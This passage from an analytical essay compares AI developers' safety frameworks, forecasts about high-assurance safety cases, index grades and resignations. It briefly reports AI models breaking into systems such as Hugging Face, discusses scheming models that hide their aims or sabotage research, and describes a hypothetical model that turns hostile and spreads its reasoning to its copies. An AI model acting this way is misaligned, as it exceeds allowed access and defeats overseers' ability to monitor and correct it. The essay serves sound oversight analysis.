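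A model can therefore reach a level before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, which suits a field where tests often can't settle the question. But this kind of definition only determines which models need protection, not how convincing the argument for that protection has to be.

Google DeepMind's lowest threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns the extra harm that people with low to medium resources could do with a model's help. According to METR, the company measures this against a world without generative AI. A careless rival's model therefore can't make Google DeepMind's model look less dangerous at this threshold. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has the same advantage.

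In the worked case, Google DeepMind would presumably find that the model had reached a level for machine learning research, and the rival wouldn't affect that finding. The company would then need measures to reduce the risk, and having none would be a reason to halt. The case is harder if it has measures but can't show that they work, because the outcome then depends on how much proof it requires of itself.

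### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

A company can promise to hold back a model's release without promising to stop developing it. METR's December 2025 comparison shows which developers had conditions for each. The table leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which had conditions for both at the time.

| Developer | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Dangers covered |
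|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomy (including AI research) |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Biological threats, cyberattacks |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research |
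| xAI | Yes | No | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Naver | Yes | No | Misuse, loss of control |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, large-scale discrimination |
| Magic | No | Yes | Cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication, biological weapons |
| Cohere | No | No | Malicious use, harmful outputs |

**Meta** makes one of the plainest promises, saying "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. But it sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios, such as a small group of people with modest skills reliably performing complex laboratory work. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta might argue that its own model no longer did so uniquely. The framework also covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological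 weapons, so the model in the worked case could trigger the promise only if it also had skills in those areas.

**Microsoft** rates a model's abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to inform its decisions about safeguards and deployment. It describes the levels in words because it wants flexibility while the science is still new. For instance, a model is high if it gives a moderately skilled person "meaningful uplift" towards a known weapon, and critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for someone with little skill. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about which description fits a model, and a company under pressure to release it would have a reason to prefer the lower rating.

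**Amazon** applies "appropriate safeguards" when its evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as past a threshold because they couldn't rule it out. Under Amazon's wording, the same ambiguous results wouldn't require it to do anything, although it could still choose to be more careful.

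**xAI** relies heavily on benchmark scores, which is useful because outsiders can check a published score against a published limit. They can't do that with a phrase like "meaningful uplift". However, xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, so it makes little commitment to following them.

Neither Amazon nor xAI had conditions for halting development. This is a serious gap, because a promise that covers only deployment would not have stopped the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

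### Developers with no published framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet published one. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, but METR looked for only one kind of document, and a Chinese company could have made commitments in another form.

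Developers that haven't published a framework also affect those that have. A competitor without a published framework could release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors. It could also keep OpenAI from using its exception, because not publishing a policy doesn't prove that a rival has no safeguards.

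## How outside analysts read and grade the statements

Outside analysts have tried to predict whether developers will ever make strong safety arguments, and to grade how prepared they are. In January 2025, before most of the admissions described so far, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that companies would probably fail to make such arguments for very powerful AI and would go ahead anyway.

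### A forecast that companies would fail

Greenblatt wrote about high-assurance safety cases, which must be auditable and show that an AI system, as its developer will use it, is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He suggested limiting the total risk over a company's lifetime to 0.25%, though he had some sympathy for 1%. For comparison, he noted that about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries die each year. Because the limit covers everything the company ever builds, a company that expected to build ten equally dangerous models could allow each one a risk of only about 0.025%.

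He meant AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all remote mental work. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of making the case for the first such AI if they build and use it within four years. That period ends in January 2029, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but readers can already check his reasons for it.

He thought the case would very likely need SL5 security. In principle, it would be enough to make stealing the model slower and more expensive than training a similar one, but he expected this would require SL5 too. He didn't think any company was likely to reach SL5 in four years, at least without crippling its productivity.

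The developer would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence would look favourable, including the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Even then, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further reduction of about 13-fold, from better evidence or from controls such as monitoring. He thought there was a 40% chance that controls could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without too great a burden, and that reduction would still leave 0.3%.

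Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could speed up the research enough to add about six years' worth of work. But five of those years would come from AI that makes research ten times faster, and the company would first need to show that this AI wasn't sabotaging the results.

Finally, he expected companies to carry on without the argument, because pausing until they could make it would probably take many years and ruin a company's competitive position, unless governments or an agreement made everyone pause. He also didn't want a relatively responsible company to pause alone in most circumstances, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks from less careful developers. He thought companies probably wouldn't stop if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might if they put that risk above 50%. He thought some would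 also hold back if they caught a model in the act of misbehaving.

### How his reasons have held up

Developers' later statements mostly support Greenblatt on security. In February 2026, Anthropic still cited RAND's judgement that SL5 wasn't possible, and it recommended only about SL4 for models that automate AI research. Wiblin, a podcast host, goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calling it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. This is his suspicion rather than a documented theft, but few developers have published enough about their security to dispel it.

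Anthropic's August judgement that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have escaped its notice might seem to count against him on scheming. But suppose the phrase means 3%, and that the company's safeguards, which it thinks "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, would work 70% of the time. The remaining risk would be

0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009

or 0.9%, more than three times Greenblatt's limit. Anthropic can lower this figure for now by arguing that its models are poor at acting covertly. It couldn't use that argument for AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything.

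The 2026 training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against the crudest version of his last reason, that companies won't give up anything for safety. However, Greenblatt had predicted that companies would accept short delays, and the 2026 delays all lasted weeks, not years. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by November to replace the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

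The reason for a pause also matters. OpenAI paused in September and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing its models misbehave, which is close to Greenblatt's exception for models caught in the act. Its August hold on some Astra work is better evidence against him, because OpenAI acted when it merely couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. But it was releasing the model within four weeks.

His reasoning about coordination is now the most out of date. In 2025, he could write that basically no company showed much public interest in it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, notes that they attached many conditions.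 Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms they could verify. Nobody offered to go first or specified what would trigger the pause.

Greenblatt also thought strong government action was unlikely to come in time, which looks less certain now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The White House has separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

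The government can also act quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes the order as a ban on releasing the technology to foreigners and reports that the government lifted it on 30 June. The order therefore had little to do with whether Anthropic's safety argument was good enough.

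Passing a law will be harder. Wiblin thinks a bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate but might not survive a presidential veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives to override. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all supported the bill, an override would also need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

Greenblatt's forecast still looks more likely right than wrong. The main way it could be wrong is if governments force everyone to slow down, which would give companies more than four years to work on the argument.

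### Are safety cases worth asking for?

Even if companies can't reach 0.25%, a weaker argument could still reduce the risk. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would do twenty times as much good as cutting it from 1% to 0.25%. Greenblatt agrees that a case for 5% is more feasible, though he thinks it would probably still need SL5. He doubts it would change much, because he expects a company that couldn't make even this case to carry on anyway. In that situation, he would prefer a plain analysis of the risk.

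Joshua Clymer, who led the work on *Safety Cases*, thinks safety cases are valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. He gives the example of a model that very occasionally turns hostile, then sends all its other copies the reasoning that convinced it. Testers might never see the first failure. While thinking about how to argue that this won't happen, Clymer realized that developers may need a mixture of AI models whose faults don't coincide. Greenblatt, by contrast, fears that people who set out to write a safety case will start looking for reasons to call the model safe. Both effects seem likely, and the written dissent in OpenAI's guidelines is a sensible precaution against the second.

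Clymer gave his view for an informal survey of experts. It is less representative than the word "survey" suggests, because only he and one anonymous expert appear to have answered by email, and the other opinions came from published work. The anonymous expert thought safety cases should probably be a large focus of AI governance, because developers want to release models that might be unsafe and should explain why they think the risk is acceptable. The experts disagreed about how much safety cases would help, but broadly agreed that the methods are immature and that nobody can yet make a comprehensive safety case about extinction-level risks.

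Clymer didn't expect companies to provide high assurance against such risks from dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years. Yet he thought it possible to be more than 90% confident that superintelligence is safe, or perhaps more than 95% after a couple of years of careful research. His argument relies on a chain of deference, in which a trusted AI system helps build and check a more capable one, which does the same for the next, up to superintelligence.

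The confidence depends on every step. If each system has a 99% chance of correctly vouching for the next, and the errors are independent, ten steps give

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. The remaining 10% is forty times Greenblatt's limit. The two therefore agree more than it first appears, since Clymer's 90% would be nowhere near a high-assurance case.

Clymer also thinks that, for now, policymakers should ask companies to report the risks they find instead of proving that their models are safe. In the nuclear industry, safety cases run to hundreds of pages and go through slow reviews, which makes them unattractive to American policymakers. Anthropic has moved towards reporting risks with its Risk Reports, while OpenAI has chosen to work towards safety cases. If outsiders can read enough of both, they may be able to tell which produces franker reasoning.

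Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, objects that his field devotes too much attention to safety cases and other demanding measures, given how unlikely companies are to adopt them. He thinks company employees avoid saying this because admitting how little delay their company would tolerate would make it sound reckless. Outsiders, in his view, avoid it because they worry that discussing less demanding measures will make those measures seem good enough, or because they hope that asking for a lot will at least lead to a compromise.

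OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, suggests that companies will adopt more than the cheapest measures, at least after a serious incident. But that is still a much smaller burden than waiting several years. Shlegeris's advice seems right for someone choosing research topics on the assumption that nothing forces companies to be more careful.

Supporters of mandatory safety cases argue that if a company couldn't proceed until it had shown that the risk was acceptable, it would have a commercial reason to invest in safety research and less to gain from rushing. Critics answer that AI developers face intelligent adversaries, unlike many of the industries where regulators use safety cases. This is a reason to adapt the method, for example by having red teams attack the safety case's assumptions, but hardly to abandon it. The commercial incentive would, however,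 depend on a reviewer who can reject the case, because a company that approves its own case has much less reason to improve it.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

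The table gives the results overall and in the three areas most relevant to a safety case. The scores use the American scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
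| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The last column is closest to Greenblatt's subject. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The experts found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which did better than the others mainly because of their research. One expert also criticised the reliance on interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

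For the framework grades, the institute used criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these documents. SaferAI's scheme has four parts:

- how thoroughly the company identifies risks
- whether it turns the risk it will tolerate into measurable thresholds
- what it plans to do about the risks, including how it will provide positive evidence of safety
- who is responsible, and who checks their work independently

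SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence, but the institute's experts did the grading. Only the third part is directly about making a safety argument, and the institute doesn't publish a separate grade for it.

The experts' comments are more informative than the letter grades. They complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. They also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and one expert thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments. Their judgment makes METR's December 2025 list of halting conditions look too generous to Google DeepMind and Meta.

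### What the grades can and can't measure

An overall grade that averages scores is a poor guide to whether a company could make a safety case, because strengths in a safety case don't make up for gaps. In Anthropic's overall grade, a B+ for sharing information partly makes up for a D+ on existential safety.

The experts could also see only part of the evidence. The institute says it can't verify what companies report, or assess how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose that spending. So the grades largely leave out whether the weights are well protected, which is one of the main claims in a safety case. Companies do get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both may be worth doing, but neither is evidence that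 a company could show that its own models are safe.

In early July, the institute gave OpenAI its highest grade for risk assessment, a C+, citing the company's broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Later that month, an OpenAI model that the company had underestimated broke into Hugging Face. The experts had graded how OpenAI looked for risks, not whether it reached the right conclusions, and a C+ did not guarantee that its models were safe.

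The grades may also be too harsh on developers that have made changes since 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. They don't reflect OpenAI's plan for safety cases or its new requirement for a review before employees use a model. That requirement addresses one of the experts' main complaints. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI. Its models are open, so users can download and modify them. That might explain low marks for some kinds of safeguard, but it also gives Mistral more need for an inability argument, because an open developer can't rely on controlling who uses its models.

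Readers can probably learn more from low grades than from high ones. A company that has published no serious tests of dangerous abilities has given a sceptical outsider nothing to assess, whatever it may know privately. A detailed framework and many tests make it possible to argue that a company's models are safe, but that argument may still fail.

### What insiders say when they leave

People who have worked at a company can describe habits that don't appear in its documents. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) dates his essay in The Atlantic to 3 October. He wrote that he had resigned that week, so he may have left in late September.

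Robinson objected more to OpenAI's culture than to any particular rule. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that its approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". In three and a half years there, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. This matters for OpenAI's plan to write safety cases because people from those industries have experience arguing that a system is safe before an accident tests it.

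Robinson is even more doubtful about showing that a model has good aims. In an interview quoted by Zvi, he called alignment a science problem and said, "we don't know how". That supports Greenblatt's view of scheming, although Zvi describes Robinson as not especially worried about existential risk. Zvi thinks this lack of worry leads Robinson to underestimate the problem, and that even the careful engineering culture Robinson wants wouldn't be enough for superintelligence.

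In response to the essay, OpenAI said that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI addressed the criticism more directly, calling the core of it "substantial and correct" and writing that safety practices from a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from the results. He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to go much further, OpenAI learned that by releasing models.

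Complaints like Robinson's are not new. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warned in his farewell letter that "the world is in peril". He didn't explain why he was leaving, so we can learn little from the letter about Anthropic's safety arguments. Zvi thinks Anthropic's safety culture is considerably better than OpenAI's, but says that many Anthropic staff expect to muddle through because they are good at running things.

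People who resign in protest are among the least satisfied, and those who stay may have shares to protect. Achiam's agreement is therefore especially useful, because he had less reason than Robinson to say the criticism was right. The criticism gives a reviewer grounds to ask for records and test results before accepting a company's account of how careful it is, though it doesn't show that any particular safety argument is wrong.

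### Candour, retreat or a case for regulation

Readers disagree about why a company would admit to the limits of its safety arguments. When Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about very advanced AI, it may be telling the truth. The statement matches what Greenblatt, Clymer and Robinson say about the state of the science, and Anthropic has published other things that make it look bad, including reports of break-ins by its own models.

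Warnings to investors are weaker evidence of candour, because disclosing a risk helps protect a company if shareholders later sue. Anthropic's 2023 admission that affirmative evidence of safety was "generally not possible today" is stronger evidence of candour, because the company was not yet preparing to sell shares to the public.

A less charitable reading is that the admission prepares people for a lower standard. The Safety Index's experts complained of moving goalposts, and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic put its 2026 admission in the same document that dropped its general promise to pause, which supports this reading. But admitting a limit doesn't always lead a company to promise less. Anthropic had made a similar admission in 2023 alongside a firm promise, and OpenAI's warning that AI is too complex for rigorous safety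 cases came with new requirements.

The word "unilaterally" suggests that a third purpose is to persuade governments to act. Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier fits this well. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, he sets out five things that AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements about safety that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

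A company can have more than one of these motives, and the wording of an admission won't show which ones it has. Its other promises are better evidence. If Anthropic gave up its promise to pause only because it couldn't keep it alone, it should be willing to make promises that don't depend on competitors, such as the minimum staffing for safety work that Williams and Freund suggest. Refusing those too would look more like a general retreat from safety commitments.

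Lobbying records would help test developers' stated interest in regulation. A company that wants binding rules should support a specific bill that could block its own models, and shouldn't try to weaken that bill in private. Its position on the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would be better evidence than another general call for legislation.

To judge whether a developer's published risk ratings are candid, outsiders would need to compare them with what its executives and researchers wrote to each other beforehand. A published "low" would look much less candid if the people who did the analysis had argued for "moderate". Auditors and embedded evaluators might be able to make this comparison if companies give them access to internal discussions as well as finished reports.

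The clearest evidence would come if governments or an agreement between developers removed the competitive pressure. A company that had said it couldn't wait because of its rivals would then have to delay its models until it could argue that they were safe, or give another reason for not delaying them.
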